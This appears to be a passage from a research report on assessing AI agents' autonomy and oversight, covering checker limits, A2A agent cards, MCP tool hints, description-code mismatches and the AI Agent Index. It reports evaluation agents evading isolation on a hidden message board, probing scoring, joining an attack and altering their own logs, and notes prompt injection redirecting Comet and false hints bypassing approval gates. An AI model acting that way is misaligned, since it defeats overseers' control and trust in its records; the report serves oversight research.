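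Zhang and colleagues say that source code alone does not contain every fact an accurate audit needs. What happens during a run may determine whether an attacker controls a web address, whether a path is inside the user's workspace and whether a permission check happens before the first side effect. They suggest recording tool calls, permission decisions and network destinations while the agent does representative work, then using those records to decide which static findings to examine first. They didn't test combining static findings with these records. Their audit covers only OpenClaw, so the detection rates may not hold for other agents.

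### A proof that no checker is perfect

Better rules would find more flaws, but no checker could be right about every agent. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on agent security, proves this using the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually finish when run on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program and input.

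In the proof, an agent is safe if no input can lead it to produce a sequence of actions that violates a fixed set of permissions, Π. Suppose there is a perfect checker, V, that correctly classifies any agent as safe or unsafe without running it.

For any program M and input w, we can build an agent with instructions to ignore all outside requests, simulate M running on w, and, if M finishes, take an action that Π forbids. We then give this agent to V.

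- If V answers "unsafe", the agent will at some point take the forbidden action. It does so only if M finishes, so M finishes on w.
- If V answers "safe", the agent will never take the forbidden action, so M runs forever on w.

Either answer reveals whether M finishes. Since M and w could be anything, V would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so V can't exist.

The halting-problem argument holds even though a language model would probably make mistakes simulating a long program without tools, because the agent could use an ordinary tool to run M. A stronger objection is that real agents have limited memory and often limited time, whereas the halting problem assumes that neither runs out. With firm limits on both, a checker could in principle try every possible run, but there would be far too many to try in practice. The objection therefore matters less for an assessor's work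 than for the theory.

### What cautious checkers can still do

The proof rules out a checker that always answers, is always right and works for every agent. A useful checker can give up one of these properties. It could answer "safe" only if the agent has no way to take a forbidden action, and "unknown" otherwise.

For the agent in the proof, this cautious checker would find a route to the forbidden action and return "unknown" without determining whether M finishes. For an agent whose only tool looks up the weather, it could correctly return "safe". If the checker identifies every route, it will never label an unsafe agent "safe", but it will return "unknown" for many agents that would never misuse their tools. ACaM makes a similar tradeoff when it reports UNKNOWN for code it can't resolve.

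The proof also concerns predicting a violation rather than preventing one. Software that checks each action as it arrives can block a forbidden one without knowing in advance whether the agent will attempt it. Similarly, if the agent's account lacks permission to delete a file, the deletion fails whether or not M finishes. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that static access controls are structurally incapable of governing agents is much broader than their theorem supports.

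They have a better argument for it that doesn't need the halting problem. An agent with permission to read email could use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password reset links. A perfectly enforced permission set would allow both, because the permission describes only the action and not the purpose and context that determine whether it is harmful.

They also argue that a system that judges each action in context can miss a harmless-looking step that prepares for a harmful one. Predicting everything the agent might do next would bring back the halting problem. A monitor can often avoid that prediction by waiting and blocking the harmful step when it comes. This works less well when no single step is forbidden and the harm comes from the combination, as in the invoice example, where an agent copied rows into a file and then asked to send them.

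One proposal would let permissions vary with how far the system can trust the agent at that moment. The system would divide a trust score, based on the agent's information and plan, by a risk score for the action. It would run the action if the ratio was high, send it to a person if the ratio was in the middle, and block it if the ratio was low. An assessor could read the thresholds in the code but couldn't tell how often the system would send actions to a person, because the trust score would depend on what the agent had just read.

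### When isolation fails in practice

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway on an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

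About 1,200 agents each ran in a separate sandbox, but they were not isolated from one another. An assessor who recorded only whether each agent had a sandbox would have been accurate but missed this, because isolation also depends on what the agents' environments share, and a description of one sandbox may not include that. A more thorough review of the whole system's configuration might have revealed the weakness beforehand. METR's investigation doesn't settle this, because it examined the agents' behaviour rather than whether such a review would have worked.

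The figures are approximate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and say these agents were often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, but METR says that, apart from omissions marked in the text, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. The central finding doesn't depend on exact counts, because even a few dozen agents on a shared message board would have shown that the isolation had failed.

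The investigators also found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making those transcripts false in places. All the alterations they saw were small. An assessor who uses run-time records to check whether a sandbox contained the agent therefore needs some that the agent can't change, such as logs from the network or the host machine.

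## What agent cards and tool descriptions declare

Assessors often can't see an agent's code or settings, especially when another company runs the agent, so they have to rely on what the provider declares. Two open protocols standardize these declarations. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another, and each provider describes its agent in an agent card. MCP connects agents to tools, and each MCP server supplies descriptions of its tools. Both kinds of declaration are mainly meant to help software find and use agents and tools, and they contain little about human oversight.

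### The A2A agent card

The provider publishes the card as a small file at a standard location on its server, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Another agent's software can fetch the file before the two agents have exchanged any messages. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the fields that this version requires. A minimal card for a flight-booking agent could look like this:

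```json
{
  "name": "Flight Desk",
  "description": "Finds and books flights for staff.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "flights.example:443",
    "protocolBinding": "GRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "book_flight",
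    "name": "Book a flight",
    "description": "Books the cheapest flight within company policy.",
    "tags": ["travel"]
  }]
}
```

The first three fields identify the agent, and `supportedInterfaces` shows where and how to contact it. The two "modes" fields show that it accepts and returns text. `skills` lists, in ordinary language, what the provider offers to do for callers. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* defines `capabilities` as the set of protocol features that the agent supports, such as streaming a response in pieces, sending notifications and using extensions to the protocol. The field does not list the tasks the agent can do.

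A card can also have optional fields for authentication. In Tyk's *A2A protocol*, the sample card for a flight agent requires callers to have two permissions, `flights:read` and `flights:write`. These permissions limit the caller, but they don't show which credentials the agent itself holds or whether, for example, it can charge the company's credit card without a limit.

| What an assessor wants to know | What the card contains |
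|---|---|
| What the agent can do | A description of each skill, which may omit tools and side effects |
| Which accounts and files the agent can use | No field; the authentication fields apply to callers |
| Which actions need a person's approval | No field |
| How long the agent can work without a person | No field; notifications suggest at most that some tasks run in the background |
| Whether the agent runs in a sandbox | No field |

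The skills therefore show part of the agent's action space, but the card shows almost nothing about its decision autonomy. The same card would fit both an L2 agent that works out an itinerary with its user and an L5 agent that buys tickets overnight. A provider could mention an approval step in a skill's description or define an extension for it, but there is no standard field for one.

These omissions are consistent with the protocol's design. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes the principle of "opaque execution", which means that agents can work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. This helps companies keep their methods private, but it also leaves assessors with less evidence.

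Public cards are also scarce. Lumar's *A2A agent card* reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, but it found no verifiable publisher of cards on the open web. An assessor will probably have to ask the provider for the card.

### What a signature proves

A client (the software that calls the agent) reads the card before it has any reason to trust the agent. Someone who altered the card in transit could send the client to a different server, remove a login requirement or advertise skills that the agent lacks. AG2's *Card Signing* gives these as reasons for providers to sign their cards.

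To sign a card, the provider's software first puts its fields in a fixed order with fixed spacing, so that the same contents always produce the same text. It then signs that text with a private key. The client formats the card in the same way, fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the address in the Flight Desk card after signing, the check fails. Signing and checking are both optional in AG2, so a client may accept an unsigned card.

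A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key signed exactly this card, but not that the card is true. The provider could sign a card that offers only flight searches for an agent that also buys tickets. If an assessor later found the purchases, the signature would still make it hard for the provider to deny having published the claim.

### MCP descriptions and their hints

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server gives the agent's software a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines its inputs. The language model chooses tools from this list. *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 specification, describes them as "model-controlled". The model can't see the tools' code, so their descriptions influence what the agent does, as well as informing anyone who assesses it.

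Developers can add four optional hints about a tool's effects.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the developer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite data | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool contacts outside systems, such as websites | True |

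Software that follows the defaults treats a tool without hints as one that may destroy data and contact outside systems. This caution is sensible for a client but a problem for a survey, because a count of "destructive" tools would include harmless ones whose developers never filled in the hints.

The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) does not guarantee that hints are accurate, and it requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The developer writes the hint and the server sends it, so a dishonest developer can label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

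A false hint in a tool's description can remove an approval gate. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a guide to the command-line version of Codex, describes how Codex uses these hints to decide when to ask the user. Codex first checks whether a tool is marked read-only and, if so, may run it without asking. Otherwise, it asks before running a tool marked as destructive or as contacting outside systems, and applies the user's approval policy to the rest. A tool that deletes data but is marked read-only could therefore run without approval. Its developer would then have increased the decision autonomy of an agent that someone else configured.

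Accurate hints can also omit important information, because none of the four covers what data a tool sends. The tool `sync_prefs`, which uploaded a news credential along with the user's preferences, could correctly declare that it changes data and contacts an outside system without revealing that it sends the credential.

*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) counts five proposals for new annotations. An MCP interest group still lists how hints relate to human oversight as an open question.

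### A survey of 177,436 tools

Even unverified descriptions can show what kinds of tools developers are building. Stein's March 2026 survey is the largest attempt to use them this way. Stein collected 73,338 candidates from GitHub repositories that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, the public registry Smithery, and two popular lists. After removing duplicates, Stein used a language model to exclude entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, and kept only servers whose README or description clearly defined their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

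The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into three classes, using a taxonomy from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perception tools, such as a concert ticket search, read data. Reasoning tools, such as a calculator, analyse data or plan. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency.

| Class | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
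|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers had published more tools for reading than for acting, but the most downloaded servers had many action tools. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server.

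To check the classifier, Stein had people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning label items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of tools, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7. The main text describes 14 people who each labelled 100 tools, but the appendix describes eight people who labelled tools and six who labelled whole servers, so the 81% may come from eight people rather than 14. The agreement is high enough to support a finding of a large change, such as the rise in action tools. It doesn't show that the tools work as described, because the model classified README text, not code.

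The class also doesn't indicate how isolated a tool is. For example, a sandboxed code interpreter and a shell with full access to the computer are both action tools.

### Why downloads are only a proxy for use

Stein has download figures for 3,854 of the servers, from NPM and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. A download counts an installation, but the agent may never call the server's tools. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every day could add a download each time, while a company that keeps its own copy of the package could use it all year without adding any. The figures also exclude servers that run remotely and most ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

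The calculation also assumes that each installation uses every tool on the server once. If a browser server has 20 action tools and 10 perception tools, one installation counts as 20 action uses and 10 perception uses, even if the agent only reads web pages. The rise to 65% is therefore good evidence that people were installing servers that can act, but weaker evidence that agents were acting more often.

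Stein collected each server's README only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so the trend reflects people choosing different servers, not changes within a server. Tools for IT work made up 90% of downloads but about 80% of uses on Smithery, which counts uses more directly. This suggests that the downloads overrepresent developers.

The survey measures action space but not autonomy, because a public list of tools can't show how someone has configured the agent. An email tool counts the same whether the agent asks for approval before sending each message or sends thousands overnight without asking.

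Stein's survey blurs this distinction when it ranks payment tools by "autonomy level", from tools that only show information about payments to tools that make payments directly. The scale mostly records what a tool can do with money, and an agent might still need approval for every payment. The number of servers with payment functions rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but the survey could miss payment tools that their developers barely described. The instructions to the classifier include an example of a server with almost no documentation, which gets the score for "no payment functionality", so missing evidence is treated as evidence that a server has no payment tools.

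### How often descriptions and code disagree

Santra and colleagues designed ACaM to work from code because they don't trust descriptions. They summarise earlier research as finding mismatches in 10% to 13% of cases, but that range comes from two studies that counted different things.

| | *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers | 10,240 servers in several programming languages |
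| Declaration | The name, description and input schema that the model sees | READMEs and similar files |
| Mismatch | The code does more, less or something else; the description is too vague; or there are undeclared side effects | The code has functions that the documents leave out |
| Result | 9.93% of tools; 35.0% of servers have at least one | 13.6% of servers |

The 10% figure is a share of tools and the 13% figure is a share of servers, so they are not a range of estimates for one quantity. For servers, the two studies found 35.0% and 13.6%.

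*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* introduced DCIChecker, which checks whether a tool's description matches its code. For each tool, it collects the main function, the project's own helper functions up to three calls away, and any sensitive operations, such as reading an environment variable. It then asks a language model whether the description and code are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, it uses a third prompt to decide. DCIChecker asks both questions because the wording affects the answer. On real tools, the first question alone found only 47% of the mismatches, while the second found all of them but raised many false alarms.

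The researchers checked 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had not. They found 8 false alarms and 5 misses, and report that it catches 97.5% of mismatches. That figure is probably too high for the full dataset, where unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. If 2.5% of all 15,123 unflagged tools are misses, as in the sample, DCIChecker missed about 380 mismatches and caught roughly 83%. About 13% of tools with a description would then have a mismatch, rather than the 11% that it flagged. These estimates are rough because they depend on only five misses. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

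The most common mismatch, at 35.4%, is a description that overstates what the code does. Most mismatches don't involve hidden capabilities, though undeclared side effects, such as changing a file's permissions or uploading data, make up 24.8%. An assessor who relied on the descriptions would therefore sometimes overestimate an agent's action space and sometimes underestimate it.

According to its description, one tool for a cryptocurrency exchange showed a confirmation prompt and required "explicit user approval before execution", but its code submitted the order without either. Someone who scored the tool from its description would have recorded an approval gate that didn't exist. A client might still ask for approval itself, but a user who believed the description could have turned off the client's prompt as unnecessary.

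MCPDiFF, the checker from Li, Ma and colleagues' *Don't believe everything you read* (2026), traces which functions call each other, has a language model summarise what they do, and compares those summaries with a summary of the documents. It then calculates how much of the code's functionality the documents cover.

| Share of functionality covered | Servers |
|---|---|
| All | 5,303 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 3,544 |
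| 40% to 80% | 1,079 |
| Less than 40% | 314 |

The 13.6% is the sum of the last two rows. The rate would be 48% if any omission counted and 3% if only the last row did, so the choice of threshold matters more than the difference between 10% and 13%.

An omission from a README is also weaker evidence than a false tool description. Li and colleagues found that the documentation for `longport-mcp`, a server for a trading service, left out functions that submit and cancel orders. Someone who read only the README could miss these functions, but the model might still receive accurate descriptions of them. Some omitted functions may be internal helpers that no agent can call.

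A third study, *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found signs of file access in 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) whose category did not suggest it. Many of these may have legitimate reasons to store files.

### Drift and concealment

A tool's description may not match its code because a developer changed the code and forgot to update the description, or because someone wanted to hide what the tool does. None of these rates distinguishes between the two causes, so a 10% rate of inaccurate descriptions doesn't mean that 10% of tools are malicious.

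Several findings suggest that mismatches between tool descriptions and code come from carelessness much more often than from deliberate concealment. Descriptions that promise more than the code does are an unlikely way to hide a dangerous function, but they are what one would expect from developers who describe features they plan to write. In addition, 8% of the servers account for 60% of the mismatches, and tools on the same server tend to have the same kind of mismatch, which could come from shared templates and habits. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports 3,449 cases of parameters described with the wrong meaning in a sample of 10,831 servers, and attributes them to developers who write the code first and the description last.

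Individual cases are harder to judge. DCIChecker found a tool described as only repeating a message, but its code also adds a secret key from the server's environment. The code alone can't show whether the extra line is an attack, a forgotten debugging aid or a deliberate demonstration of a vulnerability. A project's history could help, because drift is the likelier explanation if the description matched an earlier version of the code.

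When a tool's description doesn't match what the tool does, the cause doesn't matter for measuring action space, because the tool can do the same things either way. The cause matters more when an assessor decides whether to believe the provider's other claims. A developer who forgot to update one description may still be honest about approval gates, but an assessor probably shouldn't give the benefit of the doubt to one who hid an upload.

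### Making a declaration checkable

A declaration has to be specific for an assessor to check it against the code. DCIChecker found the description "process some data" on a tool that only inserts two values into a fixed sentence, and that description is too vague to test. "Reads files in the project folder and never uses the network" makes two claims that an assessor can test. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* recommends structured fields for side effects and suggests that registries require evidence for a tool's claims before publishing the tool.

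The declaration also has to refer to a particular version of the code. A developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes whenever the file changes, for both the description and the program. *MCP Registry Description Drift* (2026) recommends checking the hash each time the agent uses a tool, because a description that was accurate during an audit may have changed since. A2A signatures cover only the agent card, so a provider could replace the whole agent without invalidating the card's signature.

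When the assessor can't check a declaration against the tool's code, as with many remote tools, the best support for it is often a control that the tool's developer doesn't operate. For example, if a tool is declared read-only, the user can give it a credential without write access and no longer has to trust the declaration.

A2A cards and MCP hints currently lack the fields needed for claims about human approval. A useful entry would list which actions wait for approval, whether a person or another agent gives it, and what happens if nobody answers. In the Auditability Card, Nian and colleagues ask developers for similar detail about their records. With such an entry for Flight Desk, an assessor could request a booking in a test account, leave the approval unanswered and see whether the agent buys the ticket.

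## What the AI Agent Index records from public documents

The AI Agent Index, which has had two editions, covers prominent agents. Academics at MIT, Cambridge and several other universities answer the same questions about every agent covered, using public documents. An A2A agent card, by contrast, contains whatever its provider chose to include, so two cards may have little in common.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 systems as they stood on 31 December 2024. Each entry has 33 fields, including the underlying model, the tools and any procedure for shutting the system down. No field is specifically for the agent's level of autonomy, its approval gates or its sandbox. Developers published much more about what their systems could do than about safety. About 70% of the systems had public documentation, but only 19% had a published safety policy, and 7.5%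 had public information about internal safety tests.

Staufer and colleagues released the 2025 edition in February 2026 and later published it in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. It covers fewer products than the previous edition but in more detail, with 45 fields for each of 30 products, or 1,350 in all. As of December 2026, the AI Agent Index website still lists this edition as current, so the latest findings describe products as they were on 31 December 2025.

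### Which products qualify

Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates with the help of language models and kept those that met three groups of criteria.

| Group | What a product needs |
|---|---|
| Agency (all four) | Autonomy of at least L2; the ability to pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own; write access to a computer and a choice of tools; the ability to handle loosely specified and new tasks |
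| Impact (any one) | At least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars; a developer worth at least $1 billion; a developer that belongs to certain industry safety or transparency initiatives |
| Practicality (all three) | Public availability; little configuration and no programming; general-purpose use |

These rules select for both autonomy and action space. An unsupervised agent whose only tool is a calculator can't qualify because it has no write access, although Feng and colleagues would call it highly autonomous. An agent with many powerful tools that acts only when its user tells it to can't qualify either. The Index is therefore poorly suited to studying the relationship between the two properties, and it can't be used to estimate what share of AI products are highly autonomous.

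The minimum of L2 must apply to a product's most autonomous mode, because several entries have ranges that start at L1. This minimum excludes ordinary chatbots and skews the sample towards higher autonomy. It's unclear how strict it is. Staufer and colleagues require a system to do most tasks independently while relying on a person for critical decisions, and they equate this with L2. But at L2 the user and the agent plan and work side by side, so their description sounds closer to L3 or L4. Whether a product near the boundary was included could depend on whether an annotator applied the description or the definition of L2.

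The general-purpose rule excludes agents that only write code. That is probably why two candidates, Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules, are not among the 30 agents. Both can go ahead with a plan that nobody has approved. Claude Code is included because people can also use it for other work.

The change in criteria makes it hard to compare the editions. Five of the 30 products in the 2025 edition (17%) disclose internal safety results, compared with 7.5% in the first edition, but the difference could come entirely from which systems were included. More than a quarter of the systems in the first edition came from academic groups, while the second concentrates on prominent products, mostly from large companies.

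The AI Agent Index has weak support for one of its headline findings, reported on its *Further Details* page, that autonomy levels are rising as releases accelerate. The first edition recorded no autonomy levels, so the second edition's levels can't be compared with earlier ones. The page's evidence is that browser agents and deployed enterprise agents have high levels. This is a difference between kinds of product at one date, so it doesn't show a change over time.

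### How annotators filled in the entries

Seven of the paper's authors annotated the products. Each handled particular categories of fields for all 30 products, so that answers on a topic such as approval would follow one person's standards. They used documentation, company websites, demos, research papers and terms of service, and where possible they also opened accounts and explored the products. Completed fields average 14 words.

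A second annotator reviewed every answer. The two annotators disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%) and settled these by discussion. This figure is not comparable to the Fleiss' kappas from the AutoGen pilot, because the Index's second annotator reviewed existing answers, and people probably accept a plausible answer more often than they would have written it themselves. The team also used a language model with web search to look for mistakes, and people checked its suggestions.

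The companies then had four weeks to send corrections. About 23% replied, but only 4 of the 30 entries received substantive comments. The response rate for the first edition was 36%, and Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of the academic groups, which had been more willing to answer. For most products, then, nobody with inside knowledge has confirmed the entry. Companies that didn't reply may have found no errors, or may not have read the email.

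Annotators had three ways to record that a field was empty. "None found" means they found no public information, "None" means they confirmed the thing doesn't exist, and "Not applicable" means the question is irrelevant to the product. The first edition used "None" or "Unknown" whenever information was missing, so someone comparing the two datasets could easily read an old "None" as a confirmed absence.

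### How a product gets its level

To assign a level, the annotator works out what the user can do while the agent is running, compares this with the five user roles, and records a level or range with a short reason. Staufer and colleagues ran no experiments to check these levels. They also didn't analyse code, even for the seven of the 30 products with an open-source framework or harness. For those, the annotators relied on documentation and README files.

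The levels therefore depend partly on what an annotator happened to see. The AI Agent Index rates Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, as L4–L5 because the annotator hadn't encountered a situation in which it asked for approval and couldn't decide between the two levels. Someone who used Comet only to summarise web pages might never encounter one, even if it always asks before spending money. A short test with a shopping basket would have been more informative, but it would have been an experiment rather than a review of public documents.

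For platforms on which customers build their own agents, the Index rates the most capable agent a customer could readily configure. This is sensible for assessing the worst case, but the rating doesn't show how people typically use the platform, and the most autonomous configuration may not be the default.

Staufer and colleagues place the 12 chat products generally at L1–L3 and the five browser agents at L4–L5. They place the 13 enterprise products at L1–L2 while someone is designing an agent, and often at L3–L5 once the agent is deployed and a new email or database change can start it.

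The chat range has exceptions. Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, both classed as chat products, reach L4, and Staufer and colleagues rate the "deep research" feature of chat products at L3–L5. The browser range is based on few products, and it isn't entirely clear which ones. The paper names Browser Use and Comet as the two browser agents that allow no user involvement during a task, but the website lists Browser Use as an enterprise product.

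### Four meanings of a range

Most products have a range instead of a single level, and the reason for the range differs from one entry to the next.

Claude Code's range is L1–L4 because its autonomy depends on its settings. In plan mode it behaves much like a chatbot. With automatic approval on, it takes many steps with different tools and asks for clarification when necessary. A user who knows which mode is on can therefore narrow the range considerably.

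ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's agent for carrying out tasks on websites, can move between autonomy levels within a single task. According to its entry in the AI Agent Index, the user can take over the browser and hand it back, which is L2. The agent can also ask for feedback, which is L3. In some cases it continues if the user doesn't respond, which the annotator counts as L4, so the level depends partly on whether the user is paying attention.

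For enterprise platforms, the range combines a rating of L1–L2 for how much AI helps a person build an agent with a rating of L3–L5 for what the finished agent does. Only the second rating is relevant to an assessor interested in oversight of the finished agent. The design stage still matters because a person chooses the triggers and guardrails then, but they choose them before anyone knows which emails or records the agent will have to handle.

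Comet's range of L4–L5 means that the annotator wasn't sure of the level, so it isn't evidence that Comet has two modes. The midpoint of any of these ranges can't be taken as a typical level either, because the entries don't show how much time users spend at each end.

### Approval, stopping and containment

The Index has separate fields for the controls that matter most to oversight. The approval field is meant to cover which actions need approval, whether one approval applies to later actions, and whether the user can revoke it. Three command-line agents require confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, while four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments.

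| What the public documents describe | Products |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 of 30 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 of 30 |
| No guardrails at all | 9 of 30 |
| A detailed record of actions, with the model's reasoning visible | 10 of 30 |
| A summary of the reasoning, without detailed tool records | 6 of 30 |
| A "watch mode", in which the user supervises critical actions live | 5 of 30 |
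| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 of 30 |

Some enterprise platforms document a way to stop agents, but the only option is to stop all of them or withdraw the deployment. So a company with one misbehaving invoice agent might have to switch off its customer support agent as well. Someone also has to notice the problem, so a stop button is of little use without monitoring if an agent starts by itself when an email arrives at night. For many enterprise products, the public documents don't show whether anyone can monitor individual runs.

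Four of the Index's 30 products can act autonomously but have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. MobileAgent and n8n have open-source code, so a programmer could check it for a stop control. Reading code and reading documents would work well together here, because the Index narrows the search to two repositories.

Documented sandboxes are mostly in developer tools and browser agents. Enterprise platforms tend to offer guardrails that customers can set up, and 7 of the 13 describe such options but no sandbox. Each customer then has to decide what to prevent the agent from doing, and an Index entry can't show those decisions.

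Some fields concern people who never agreed to use the agent. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Six products identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. ChatGPT Agent is the only product that attaches a cryptographic signature to each web request, so websites can confirm where the request came from. The signature would help an investigator connect an action to the agent afterwards, but it doesn't make the agent less autonomous.

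### What "None found" can prove

Developers publish much less about safety, evaluation and impact than about the other subjects the Index covers. Eight of the 45 fields concern these topics, which makes 240 answers across the 30 products. The annotators found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. The share is 66% for enterprise products, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. By the Index's overall count, 92 of the other 1,110 answers are missing, or about 8%.

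A "None found" entry is harder to interpret for any one product. If it appears in the sandbox field, the product may have no sandbox, or the developer may keep the details private for security reasons or share them only with customers who have signed a contract. The information could also be in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two that the team covered, or on a page that the annotators overlooked. Only one of five Chinese companies has a documented safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues warn that the others may comply with standards without publishing the fact.

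Nine of the 30 products have a documented sandbox, but the number that have one may be higher, depending on how often developers document them. If developers document 60% of the sandboxes they use, about 15 products have one. If they document only 30%, all 30 do. The true percentage is unknown, so nine is a minimum, assuming the documents are accurate. A product can also offer a sandbox without every session running inside it. Claude Code has a documented sandbox, for example, but users have to turn it on.

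If a developer's documents don't mention a sandbox, that can still be weak evidence that it doesn't have one, because a developer with a good sandbox has a commercial reason to mention it, particularly to companies that ask about security. The omission is stronger evidence when the developer has published long documents about every other protection than when it is a start-up with a two-page manual. A buyer may also reasonably refuse to give credit for anything undocumented. *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, lowers Breeze's defence score because nobody has documented that its agents run in isolation. This approach gives the vendor a reason to publish more, but the resulting score depends on both the protections and how well they are documented.

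In one of the eight safety fields, unlike the others, "None found" could be good news, because the field records known incidents or reported vulnerabilities. Staufer and colleagues note that Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight fields. ChatGPT Agent has information in every field except this one. The incident listed for Claude Code is an espionage campaign in which attackers used it. Counting completed fields therefore makes ChatGPT Agent look slightly less transparent than Claude Code because nobody had reported an incident with ChatGPT Agent. A safety score based on the number of completed fields should leave this one out.

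Extensive documentation can also say little about an agent's autonomy. HubSpot, which sells software for managing sales and customer relations, has a trust page for its *Breeze Agents* that lists the same three security frameworks for every agent, whether the agent resolves customers' tickets or suggests topics for blog posts. The list may reassure buyers, but it doesn't show which actions need a person's approval or how to stop an agent that has gone wrong.

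### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Staufer and colleagues examine one product from each category in detail. The table combines their account with the individual entries for ChatGPT Agent and Comet.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | L2–L4 | L4–L5, with the annotator unsure which | L1–L3 during design; L5 when data changes or events start the agent |
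| Approval | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | "Not applicable" | Required by default, but automatically started agents can run without it |
| Containment | A virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, with limited network access from its terminal | None found | No separate environment described; acts mainly on internal databases and company tools |
| Evaluation | Its own system card, plus outside tests of biological risks | No published results or outside testing | A penetration test without published methods or results; compliance certificates |

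The most questionable answer in the table is "Not applicable" for Comet's approval requirements, because approval is relevant to an agent that can order groceries and manage an inbox. The annotator hadn't seen Comet ask for approval, so "None found" would have been more accurate. A reader who takes the definitions literally would conclude that approval requirements don't apply to Comet.

Comet may have offered users some control. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, a report from India's accounting institute that predates the Index's cut-off, describes a prompt that lets users browse for themselves, allow Comet to browse once, or authorise it to act automatically from then on. It also mentions safeguards for high-stakes actions. Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks*, however, reports no documented approval gates for individual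 actions in the default consumer version. Both could be right, because permission to start browsing is separate from approval of an individual action, such as a purchase. Still, the Index entry would have described users' control more fairly if it had mentioned the initial choice.

The table also shows why readers need to consider a system's autonomy level alongside the other rows. Breeze can reach L5 and Comet may too, but they can do very different kinds of damage.

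Comet works in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to a bank, an email account and several shops. According to Adversa AI, Comet can affect only what that logged-in session can reach. It may be able to affect more, because the Index's incident field mentions a hidden interface that could run commands on the computer itself. The action space field lists only actions in the browser, so someone who read that field alone would miss this. Researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, also found that instructions hidden in a web page could redirect Comet, so a stranger who controls a page might be able to make some use of the victim's accounts.

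Breeze mostly acts inside HubSpot. Staufer and colleagues call this a natural sandbox that limits its effect on the outside world, but in this report's terms it is a narrower action space, because nothing isolates the agent. Customers can widen that space. HubSpot's *Create an agent tool* explains that a custom tool can package API calls (requests to other software), so a developer might connect an agent to systems beyond the customer database. Some ready-made agents also affect outsiders. HubSpot's prospecting agent carries out personalised sales outreach, and a mistake could reach many potential customers before anyone at the company using it saw the mistake.

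Comet at L5 could empty one person's bank account, while a Breeze agent at L5 could corrupt a company's customer records or send embarrassing emails in the company's name. Which is worse depends on the user and the company. A regulator who set the same requirements for both because they share a level would ignore the difference in the harm they could do, which matters most to the people affected.

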